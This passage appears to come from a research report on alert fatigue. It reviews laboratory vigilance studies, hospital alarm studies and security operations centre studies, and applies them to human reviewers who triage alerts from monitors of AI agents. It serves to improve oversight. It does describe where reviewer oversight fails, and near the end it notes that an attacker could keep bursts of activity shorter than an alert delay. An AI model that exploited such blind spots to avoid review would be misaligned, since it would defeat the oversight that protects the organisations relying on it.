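In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). In his laboratory experiment, published in 1948, observers watched a clock-like hand move in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes a robust decline in performance after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

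People also miss rare targets even when they haven't been watching for long. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

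Reviewers see only flagged actions, so the relevant prevalence for them is the monitor's precision. In the running example, 3% of flagged actions are harmful, compared with 0.02% of all actions. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had a prevalence between 2% and 5%, a range that includes the running example. The security operations centre where one alert in 10,000 concerned a true attack is far below that range.

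### False alarms and false reassurance

The "cry-wolf" effect, which Shlomo Breznitz described in 1984, is the loss of trust in an alarm that has repeatedly been false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured it in 138 students who performed a demanding task while alarms went off. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

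In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested a wider range of alarm reliabilities. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. When a red light came on, they had five seconds to send the container back or let it pass. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, and the researchers told the students the real figures after a practice round. By the second half of the experiment, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all of them when at least 70% were.

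Individual students differed widely from these averages. Among the 35 students whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some of them and three responded to nearly all. A team of reviewers could therefore have a reasonable average response rate while some members ignore almost every alarm. The experiment also lasted less than an hour, which suggests that people can learn to disregard alarms long before ordinary fatigue could set in.

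Over-reliance is the opposite problem, in which people trust a usually correct machine and stop checking for what it has missed. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on it in 2010 under the name automation complacency. In later experiments, Manzey and colleagues measured it by how people responded to a green light, which meant that the system had found nothing wrong. In one version, students could inspect a container themselves. They checked almost no green lights when 98% of these were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. Other students, who were given an additional task, checked only about 9% of green lights when 93% were correct.

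The additional task also produced overload. When only 10% of alarms were true, the students with the additional task ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. None of the 16 students in the equivalent group without the task ignored that many. Overload can affect even a rested reviewer on the first morning of the job. At five minutes each, the 516 daily alerts in the running example would take 43 hours to review, so a single reviewer would have to skip most of them.

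### Less able or less willing

A reviewer who starts to miss harmful actions may have become less able to distinguish them from harmless ones, or less willing to report them. Signal detection theory separates these two failures by treating the reviewer as a second detector, with a threshold and a curve like the monitor's. The theory assumes that each alert gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious the action is. Harmful actions seem more suspicious on average, but some harmless actions seem more suspicious than some harmful ones.

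Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is how suspicious an alert has to seem before the reviewer reports it, measured from the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to report harm. If the reviewer reports a share H of the harmful alerts and a share F of the harmless ones, then

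d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The formulas assume that both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width.

The table shows an invented reviewer in the first week, followed by three ways in which the same person might get worse.

| | Harmful alerts reported | Harmless alerts reported | d′ | c |
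|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later, less able | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Later, less willing | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, dismisses 18% of alerts unread | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

In the running example, the reviewer reports about 13 of the 16 harmful alerts a day in the first week. This later falls to about 11, whether the reviewer has become less able to tell harmful alerts from harmless ones or less willing to report alerts. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) criticises vigilance research for relying on this number alone, since it cannot show which change caused the fall. The two changes have opposite effects on how many of the 500 harmless alerts a day the reviewer wrongly reports. That number is about 80 in the first week, and it rises to 155 when the reviewer becomes less able but falls to 35 when the reviewer becomes less willing. A manager who looked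 only at wrong reports would conclude that the less willing reviewer had improved.

The less willing reviewer can still tell the alerts apart, so a lower criterion would restore the original performance. The organisation could stress the harm a missed attack does, or stop penalising people for reports that turn out to be harmless. Lowering the criterion would backfire with the less able reviewer, who could get back to 84% only by reporting about half of all harmless alerts, or 250 a day. This reviewer needs rest, training or more information about each alert. If the reviewer is dismissing alerts unread, the organisation has to reduce the number of alerts or hire more people.

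Rarity mainly makes people less willing to report a target. Caruso and colleagues found that low prevalence raised people's criterion for reporting a target by an average of 1.80 standard deviations. The average change in sensitivity was 0.13, which they could not distinguish from zero. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in the criterion, so the true average may be lower than 1.80. Attempts to reduce missed targets fit this pattern. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. The bursts also increased false alarms, as a lower criterion would.

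Researchers still disagree about when long watches reduce sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other signals. In a 1979 experiment by Parasuraman, which Klein and Feltmate describe, people listened for occasional target sounds over three 15-minute blocks. In all four versions of the task, they reported fewer targets and made fewer false reports as time passed, which suggests they became more reluctant to report a sound. Their sensitivity fell only when sounds came quickly, at 30 a minute, and they had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in a much wider range of tasks.

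Some of these losses may come from the way researchers measured them. If observers make almost no false reports to begin with, that number cannot fall much further, so a stricter criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity. Periods of inattention can look like one too, as the last row of the table shows. When researchers reanalysed one large study with a method that allowed for such lapses, they found evidence for lapses instead of lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity losses altogether. A study of alert reviewers would have the same measurement problem if the reviewers rarely reported anything as harmful.

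### Whether ignoring false alarms is a mistake

The students who ignored nearly every alarm in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment had good reason to, because they could not tell true alarms from false ones. They gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one. Suppose 30 out of 100 alarms are true. Ignoring all of them gives 70 correct decisions and 80 points. Responding to a random 30% gives 58 correct decisions and 32 points, and responding to every alarm gives 30 correct decisions and a loss of 80 points. Ignoring alarms also saved time, and students whose alarms were mostly false completed more supply orders. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found something similar among student pilots, who complied less with a warning system that gave more false alerts but did better at their main task.

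By this standard, the behavior of the students who matched their responses to the alarms' reliability is harder to explain than that of the students who ignored the alarms. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who matched their responses were reluctant to disregard alarms completely, so they compromised.

The argument depends on the point values, however. At the running example's precision, a reviewer has to examine about 32 alerts to find one harmful action. That is worthwhile if stopping the action is worth more than 32 reviews, which it easily is when the action would delete a customer database. But the reviewer may be the one who does the reviewing, while the organisation suffers the loss if the database is deleted. If managers judge reviewers by how many alerts they close, it can be rational for a reviewer to dismiss alerts even though this is dangerous for the organisation.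 The incentives are then at fault, and training the reviewer to be more alert will probably achieve little.

People also behave differently when they can check whether an alarm is true. In the second experiment, 80 students could inspect a container in about eight seconds, and the result was always correct. Even when 90% of alarms were false, checking was the most common response, and this group made the correct decision on 98% of alarms. Another 60 students needed about 14 seconds per check, and only three of them ignored more than 80% of alarms. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared, although the points system gave students no special reason to avoid misses.

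Checking alarms took time away from other work. In the three groups whose alarms were true at most half the time, students completed about 19% fewer supply orders than in the first experiment. It makes sense that the cry-wolf effect returned under a heavier workload, because each check then displaced more of the other work.

Evidence from air traffic control contradicts these laboratory results. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close together. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore true alerts or respond late to them more often, and aircraft did not lose their required separation more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

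The experiments on checking make this result less surprising. Controllers already watch the aircraft on radar, so they can judge most alerts at once, and slightly more than half of the alerts in the study were true. The study also compared facilities, which may differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. Other studies report higher rates than 47%. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in comparable American facilities were a nuisance, and *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) counted 313 false alerts out of 315 in one West African airspace. The good performance that Wickens and colleagues observed may not hold when nearly all alerts are false.

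### When rarity makes people see more threats

People can become more likely to see a threat as threats become rarer, whereas the low-prevalence effect suggests that reviewers will report too little when harm is rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces, ranging from unthreatening to very threatening, and asked whether each person was a threat. For some students, the share of faces from the threatening half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students became more likely to call a face a threat when it appeared late in the experiment than early. Students who saw a constant 50% did not change.

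The effect also appeared when another 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 studies described in written proposals. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In related experiments on whether dots were blue or purple, the effect persisted when the researchers warned people about the change, told them to be consistent and offered a bonus for doing so.

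Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) studied the two opposing effects together. Their experiments indicate that which effect occurs depends on feedback, as Caruso and colleagues explain. People who learn after each decision whether they were right discover that targets are rare and become reluctant to report them. Without feedback, people may start to doubt their idea of what a target is and widen it. This widening does not always happen. In studies of road hazards and blood cells, withholding feedback removed the reluctance without making people report too much.

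People who review alerts get feedback on only some of their decisions. A reviewer who escalates an alert will often hear that the action was harmless, since most flagged actions are. One who dismisses a harmful action may never find out. Because most of the feedback is that the action was harmless, reviewers would probably become more reluctant to report harm. The widening that Levari and colleagues observed seems more likely where nobody follows up on escalated alerts.

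### What a reviewer of novel agent behaviour would face

The cry-wolf effect is probably the main risk for someone who reviews novel agent behaviour, because legitimate novel actions cause many false alerts and are hard to check. They are harder to check than the containers in Manzey and colleagues' simulated plant, where easy and conclusive checks protected the students from the effect. To find out whether the purchasing agent was right to use an unfamiliar supplier, a reviewer might have to read the agent's instructions, look up a spending limit and call the buyer, and might still not know.

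Novel actions are also harder to judge, even before any fatigue develops. A person who has never seen a tool will struggle to tell its proper use from its misuse, even when rested and willing to report harm. If reviewers do badly on novel alerts, an organisation should compare them with newcomers to the job before blaming alert fatigue.

Over-reliance mostly affects how reviewers treat actions that raise no alert. In the running example, more than 99.99% of these actions are harmless, a higher share than for any of the green lights in the experiments, so reviewers will have little reason to examine them. The vigilance decrement should matter more for a developer who watches an agent work for hours than for someone who takes alerts from a queue. Overload is most likely when many agents start unfamiliar work at the same time.

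Field studies can test several predictions that follow from these mechanisms:

- If distrust is the cause, the same reviewer should respond less to the types of alert that are more often false, even within a single shift.
- If overload is the cause, responses should worsen as the queue grows and recover when it shrinks.
- If a long watch is the cause, responses should decline during a shift and recover after a break.
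- If past exposure has dulled the reviewer's responses, as the term "alert fatigue" implies, they should stay poor after a rest and for some time after the alerts have become more reliable.

Nurses' response times can show whether people slow down after many false alarms, and the approval records of Claude Code users can show whether people accept more of an agent's actions as they gain experience. Researchers can't use either to distinguish a loss of ability from a loss of willingness unless they also know which alarms or actions involved real danger. One way is to mix in test alerts whose correct answers they already know.

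## Evidence from hospital alarms

Hospital studies can show whether people respond less well to alarms over a shift or a career, because nurses hear bedside alarms for years, whereas the students in the laboratory experiments heard alarms for about an hour. However, researchers in hospitals cannot control how many of the alarms are true.

### How limits and delays produce alarms

A bedside monitor measures vital signs such as heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Each vital sign has a lower limit, an upper limit or both, and the monitor sounds an alarm when a measurement stays outside them for a set time. These limits work like the threshold of an agent monitor. Widening them reduces the number of alarms but means that more emergencies are missed.

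*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) describes the alarm settings in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns. The monitor averages oxygen saturation over ten seconds. If the average drops below 80% and stays there for another ten seconds, the monitor sends a critical alarm to the nurse's handheld device. A drop below 85% produces a less urgent alarm. The critical alarm for a slow heartbeat has no such delay and goes off as soon as the heart rate falls below 80 beats a minute.

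Delaying alarms works because most alarms are short. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less.

Monitors also analyse the heart's electrical signal and raise an alarm when it resembles a dangerous rhythm. They sound the alarm for a stopped heart, for example, when they detect no beat for five or six seconds. False alarms are easy to trigger, since even a patient brushing their teeth can shake the electrodes enough to produce a signal that resembles a life-threatening rhythm.

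### False alarms and alarms that need no action

The toothbrush alarm is false because the monitor misreads the patient's condition. Other alarms are true but need no action, as when a patient's heart rate is above the limit but doctors already know and are treating the cause. Both kinds would count as false alarms in the running example, since neither concerns harm. Better measurement would prevent the first kind, but only a different limit or rule would prevent the second.

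Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), measured how many alarms in an American children's hospital were valid and how many were actionable. An alarm was valid if it correctly identified the patient's condition, and actionable if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In intensive care, 75.6% of 1,014 alarms were valid but only 12.9% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, 38.9% of 1,431 were valid and 1.0% were actionable.

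Most of the unnecessary alarms in intensive care were correct. Heart-rate alarms there were valid 95.4% of the time but actionable only 1.0% of the time, so a perfect sensor would have removed few of the unnecessary ones. An agent monitor that flags an unfamiliar supplier has the same problem, because the flag is accurate even when no one needs to act on it.

The largest count comes from Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. They recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients in five San Francisco intensive care units over 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

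Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms of six heart-rhythm types and found that 88.8% were false. Even the true ones rarely needed treatment. Guidelines recommend treating ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, when it lasts at least 30 seconds. Only 12 of 168 true alarms for this rhythm were for episodes that long, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended every episode.

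A few patients caused a large share of the alarms. One patient accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms that the nurse scientists judged, because the heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the electrode recordings. Another had an irregular rhythm and an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, while the alarm limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

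An algorithm that checked all the heart recordings the monitors already collected could have prevented many of the false alarms without loosening the alarm limits. The monitors made seven electrical recordings of each heart, and in 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one of the seven showed a clear heartbeat.

Published figures for the share of alarms that need action range from below 1% to 36%, and some of this variation comes from how studies define such alarms. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) describes an older study of 2,176 alarms in intensive care. About 68% were false, 26% went off because staff were handling the patient, and 5% led to a change in treatment. The share of useless alarms in this study could be 68%, counting only false alarms, or 94%, if alarms set off by handling the patient are included.

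The choice of patients and alarm types matters too. An earlier American database had only 48 alarms per bed per day, about a quarter of the San Francisco figure. Drew and colleagues think this is because it included only patients with a pressure sensor in an artery, who are usually sedated and move less. In their own data, the share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for a type of slow heartbeat, so their overall figure of 88.8% depends on how common each type was. Excluding the patient with 5,725 alarms would still leave the overall share at about 80%, even if all of that patient's alarms were false.

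### How nurses respond

The press reported in 2010 that a patient at an American hospital had died after several low heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Such cases show that missed alarms can be fatal, but they do not show whether frequent alarms made the staff less responsive. Interviews cannot show this either. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, asked 20 nurses and managers in Beijing what causes alarm fatigue, but did not time their responses to alarms.

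Bonafide and colleagues put cameras in patients' rooms and filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. They timed how long a nurse outside the room took to enter or look in after a potentially critical alarm. They then compared this time with the number of alarms from the same child in the previous two hours that had needed no action.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response | Ward, modelled response | Ward, observed median | Ward, time by which nurses had answered 75% |
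|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The modelled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. The observed times on the ward show that after 80 or more unnecessary alarms, nurses answered half of the new ones at least as quickly as before but left a quarter for almost an hour or longer. This looks more like nurses setting some alarms aside than slowing down in general. The figures for 80 or more unnecessary alarms come from only 27 responses in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

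The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the children were, and either could explain the result. Slow responses could cause the high alarm counts instead of the reverse, because a child's monitor may keep sounding while the nurse is busy with another patient. The nurses also knew about the cameras, and four of the 36 said this made them respond faster.

According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the same group filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours in a larger study, published in 2017, and analyzed several possible explanations together. This time, the number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours did not predict how quickly nurses responded. Nurses responded faster when they had only one patient, which is consistent with overload, and a little more slowly with each hour of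 the shift, which is consistent with the effect of a long watch. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms.

Nurses with less than a year of experience also responded faster than their colleagues. The researchers suggested that years of exposure to unnecessary alarms may matter more than exposure in the past two hours. But new nurses may also respond faster because they cannot yet tell which alarms are safe to leave, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

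The 2017 study also gives a reason not to treat slow responses as failures. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms (0.4%) were actionable, well below the 3% precision of the running example. Yet nurses responded to the actionable alarms in less than a minute on average, compared with several minutes for alarms in general. They seem to have been good at predicting which alarms mattered, although 50 alarms are too few to estimate how often they would miss one.

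Joshi and colleagues found similar selectivity among nurses caring for ten newborns over 2,369 hours of monitoring. A camera in each room took a picture every five seconds, and a senior nurse examined the pictures taken around each alarm. When a critical alarm sounded in a room with no nurse, one arrived within 90 seconds 26% of the time. The odds of a response were 1.47 times as high for a slow heartbeat as for low oxygen, but only 0.35 times as high for a ventilator alarm. Each additional 20 seconds that an alarm lasted raised the odds by 15%.

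In a questionnaire, the nurses rated slow-heartbeat alarms as the most reliable, so these differences are what we would expect if people respond in proportion to reliability. But a simpler explanation for much of the low response rate is that most alarms ended before a nurse could walk to the room. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds, and the median slow-heartbeat alarm lasted six. Nurses could also check the baby's readings on other screens before deciding whether to go.

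Differences between the babies accounted for 30% of the variation in responses. Nurses responded less to babies with chronic lung disease, whose alarms rarely needed action, and more to those with acute illnesses such as sepsis. The researchers did not measure how many alarms each nurse had recently heard, so their results show how nurses choose between alarms but not whether repeated alarms make them less responsive. They also studied only one hospital, which had experienced staff, and chose babies likely to set off many alarms.

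Evidence from Sweden suggests that if frequent alarms slow staff responses, they do so mainly for less urgent alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments. The median time until someone confirmed an alarm was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. The two busier departments had about 120 alarms an hour. The researchers estimated that doubling that rate would add about one second to the median for high-severity alarms and 25 seconds for low-severity ones. However, confirming an alarm takes only a moment and does not prove that anyone examined the patient.

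### Repeated alerts in patient records

Doctors also receive written alerts from electronic patient records, and these resemble agent alerts more closely than a monitor's beeps do. An alert may warn that two drugs interact or remind the doctor that a vaccination is due, and the doctor accepts or overrides it.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used such records to compare two explanations of alert fatigue. If clinicians are overloaded, they should accept fewer alerts when they have more work or more uninformative alerts. If they become desensitised, they should accept a new alert less often as the months pass. The study covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York over three and a half years, and included about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts.

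For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14%. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference to how often they accepted alerts. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Each increase of five percentage points in this share separately reduced acceptance by 10%, for example from 20% to 18%.

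The researchers found little sign of desensitisation. They could follow only six new reminders for long enough, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for just one, a flu vaccination reminder. Many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised study with the opposite result, in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

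Workload may still matter. A yearly total of visits doesn't measure how rushed a doctor was when a particular alert appeared, and the additional task affected the students in Manzey and colleagues' study while they were doing it. The effect of repetition is also uncertain, because clinicians who get many repeated reminders may differ from their colleagues in other ways. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats. Some were probably inattentive, while others had a good reason the first time that still applied, but nobody checked which overrides were mistakes.

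Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so repeated alerts could hardly have lowered acceptance further.

### Wider limits, longer delays and individual settings

Hospitals can greatly reduce alarms by changing a few settings. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* describes a reanalysis of more than 150,000 hours of readings from general wards. Lowering the oxygen limit from 88% to 80% would have removed 88% of the alarms, and a 15-second delay would have removed 71% of the rest. Together, the two changes would have left about one alarm in 29. In studies that Fernandes and colleagues cite, delays reduced false alarms by 25% to 67%.

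A reanalysis of old readings cannot show whether patients would have been safe under new alarm settings, because no patients were treated under those settings. In Drew and colleagues' data, a 30-second delay before ventricular tachycardia alarms would have eliminated 93% of the true alarms, and none of the eliminated alarms met the guideline for treatment. But the 12 remaining episodes were all life-threatening emergencies, and the alarm for each would have sounded 30 seconds later. Drew and colleagues considered that delay too extreme. A ten-second delay would still have eliminated 85% of the true alarms.

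Setting limits for each patient avoids some of this trade-off, since a limit that suits one patient may be far too tight for another. A Taiwanese nurse interviewed for *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) described starting with the standard settings and learning to widen them for stable patients but not for those in danger. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) includes an American study that adjusted heart-rate and breathing limits by 15%. Alarms needing no action fell by 43%, apparently without compromising safety.

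Finding no harm under new alarm limits is weak reassurance unless the study is large, because missed emergencies are rare. If none of 300 patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%.

Many studies measure only what staff do. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) found that nurses who received a reminder tool adjusted limits more often than a control group. Their response times and the number of repeated alarms also improved, but these were compared with the nurses' own earlier performance. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) reports that the share of alarms that nurses handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after an intensive care unit introduced an alarm-management manual. *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*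 (2025), a before-and-after study of anaesthesia staff, notes that such research still needs to include patient outcomes.

*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested alarms that warn staff when a patient at risk of falling starts to get up. Wards that used fewer of these alarms did no worse on falls than wards that continued as usual, within a margin set for the trial. The result for wards that tried to eliminate the alarms was inconclusive. This is the strongest evidence here that a hospital can safely cut back alarms, but these alarms may never have prevented many falls, so the trial does not show that hospitals could safely do the same with heart or oxygen alarms.

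### How far the comparison with agents goes

Doctors broadly agree on ranges for vital signs. A heart rate of 20 is an emergency in almost any adult, whereas no number of files deleted or dollars spent is dangerous for every agent. But the medical ranges are not fully settled. Drew and colleagues' hospital silenced its alarms for one heart rhythm because guidelines say it needs no treatment, while another hospital gave the same rhythm its most urgent alarm so that nurses would not overlook it.

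A bigger difference is that hospital alarms are easier to check than agent actions. The nurse scientists in Drew and colleagues' study could classify all but 15 of the 12,671 alarms as true or false, and pairs of them agreed on 95% of a sample they both judged. A nurse at the bedside can also see whether the patient is awake and breathing. Reviewers of a novel agent action have no comparable way to check it, so they will probably cope less well than nurses with the same share of false alarms.

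A monitor that blocks an action before it runs gives the reviewer more time than a nurse has when a patient's heart stops. A suspended payment, for example, can usually wait ten minutes. Hospital studies mostly measure how quickly staff respond, but for a blocked action it matters more whether the reviewer makes the right decision. The studies provide little evidence about that because so few of the alarms in them needed action.

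Alarm delays are hard to transfer from hospitals to AI agents. They work in hospitals because harmless changes in a vital sign usually pass within seconds, while dangerous ones tend to persist. An agent can delete a database in less than a second, so waiting to see whether the deletion continues would not help. Waiting makes more sense for behaviour that builds up gradually and can be undone, such as an unusual number of failed logins. Even then, an attacker who knows about the delay can keep each burst of activity shorter than it, whereas patients do not try to evade their monitors.

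The uneven distribution of alarms is more likely to carry over to AI agents. An agent whose normal work lies just beyond a limit could produce thousands of alerts, as the patient with a heart rate of 135 did, and an organisation should look for such agents before it changes the threshold for every agent. Repeated alerts are also an obvious thing to reduce, but an agent monitor needs a stricter definition of a repeat than "same patient, same reminder". If a reviewer has approved a delete command for temporary files, the same command aimed at customer records should still raise an alert.

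## Evidence from security analysts and from people approving agents' actions

Monitoring AI agents is more like a security analyst's work than a nurse's. Security alerts concern the actions of people and programs, and some of those people are trying to avoid detection. Developers who approve an agent's commands are already supervising agents, but researchers have only recently begun to study how well they do it.

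### The alert queue in a security operations centre

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Detection tools compare traffic and logs with rules and raise alerts, which a central system collects, combines and puts in a queue. Ndichu and colleagues describe the usual division of labour, in which first-tier analysts sort the queue and second-tier analysts investigate what the first tier escalates. A third tier does forensic work and hunts for attacks the tools missed. A first-tier analyst might check whether the activity behind an alert is continuing and which programs were running on the server, then close the alert or escalate it.

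Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted the alerts at a centre that protects a supercomputing facility in Illinois. Its network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts over 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022. The monitor averaged about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 24,000 from December 2020, after the centre had improved its rules and begun blocking some attackers automatically. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the later alerts, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. Reviewing those at five minutes each would take about 1,150 hours a day, so the analysts can have examined only a small fraction individually.

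The researchers sorted the alerts from the later period by cause.

| Cause | Alerts, December 2020 to July 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The figure of one alert in 10,000 that Ndichu and colleagues cite comes from the first row. The figure depends almost entirely on one break-in to a database server, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts about successful attacks. Without that break-in, 13 of the 14.4 million alerts would have concerned a successful attack, or about one in 1.1 million.

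That incident also shows that a response can be slow for reasons other than fatigue. The attacker got in through an account with no password, and the login set off no alert. The first alert came at 3:44 in the morning, when the server began scanning other machines, and an analyst recognised the attack at 7:11. In the centre's incident reports from the past 20 years, attacks began more often outside working hours than during them, but staff discovered most attacks during working hours, especially between eight and ten in the morning. Having too few staff on duty outside working hours would explain this pattern at least as well as fatigue would.

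### Benign triggers and legitimate novelty

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but concerns activity with a legitimate explanation. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, took the term from one of the 21 people they interviewed at seven operations centres. The 99% in their title comes from one analyst's remark about the alarms at one centre, and they concluded that most of those false positives were benign triggers. Estimates varied widely in their separate survey of 20 practitioners, where one reported that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat and another reported 50 in 200.

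One interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name. Those words form a database command that deletes a table of data, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database. At another centre, analysts noticed a huge amount of unusual network traffic, which the networking team sitting next to them could not explain either. The cause was a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the analysts.

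The new security tool is much like an agent's order from an unfamiliar supplier. Both are unusual, so an alert about either is accurate, and a more precise detector would still raise it. The reviewer needs to know whether someone authorised the activity, which the alert does not show. Benign triggers are therefore the closest existing parallel to legitimate novelty. Hospital alarms that are valid but need no action are a looser parallel, because nurses can check them more easily.

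Even with help from two of the centre's analysts, Yang and colleagues could not determine the cause of almost a quarter of the alerts. They also found that the most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the centre's team had set up to test the blocking system.

The parallel is weaker for repetition. About 94% of the benign triggers that Yang and colleagues identified had one of three causes: security tests by outside firms working with the centre, failures in its own logging, and outside organisations' websites hosted on its network. An analyst can learn each cause once and add an exclusion to the rule. However, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) found in *The Exclusion Ratchet* that maintainers add exclusions far more often than they withdraw them. An agent that improvises may never take the same novel action twice, so its reviewers have less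 chance to learn from earlier alerts. Similarly, one analyst in the interviews said that tools that learn what is normal raise many false alarms because people do not do the same thing every day.

### How little of the security research measures missed attacks

Yang and colleagues found that four of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant network alert. The centre learned of those four from account owners or from other teams and tools. But the data do not record which alerts an analyst opened, dismissed or never reached. The study therefore shows how many unhelpful alerts a team can face, but not whether those alerts made anyone more likely to dismiss a real attack.

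Evidence on that question comes mostly from analysts' own accounts. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often raised false positives, and 12 agreed that the number of alerts was overwhelming. An earlier interview study found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. The two findings are compatible if analysts blame a tool only when it misfires and do not count benign triggers as misfires. Incentives also differ between centres. Some judge analysts by how many cases they close, while analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks said they escalated too much for fear of missing something.

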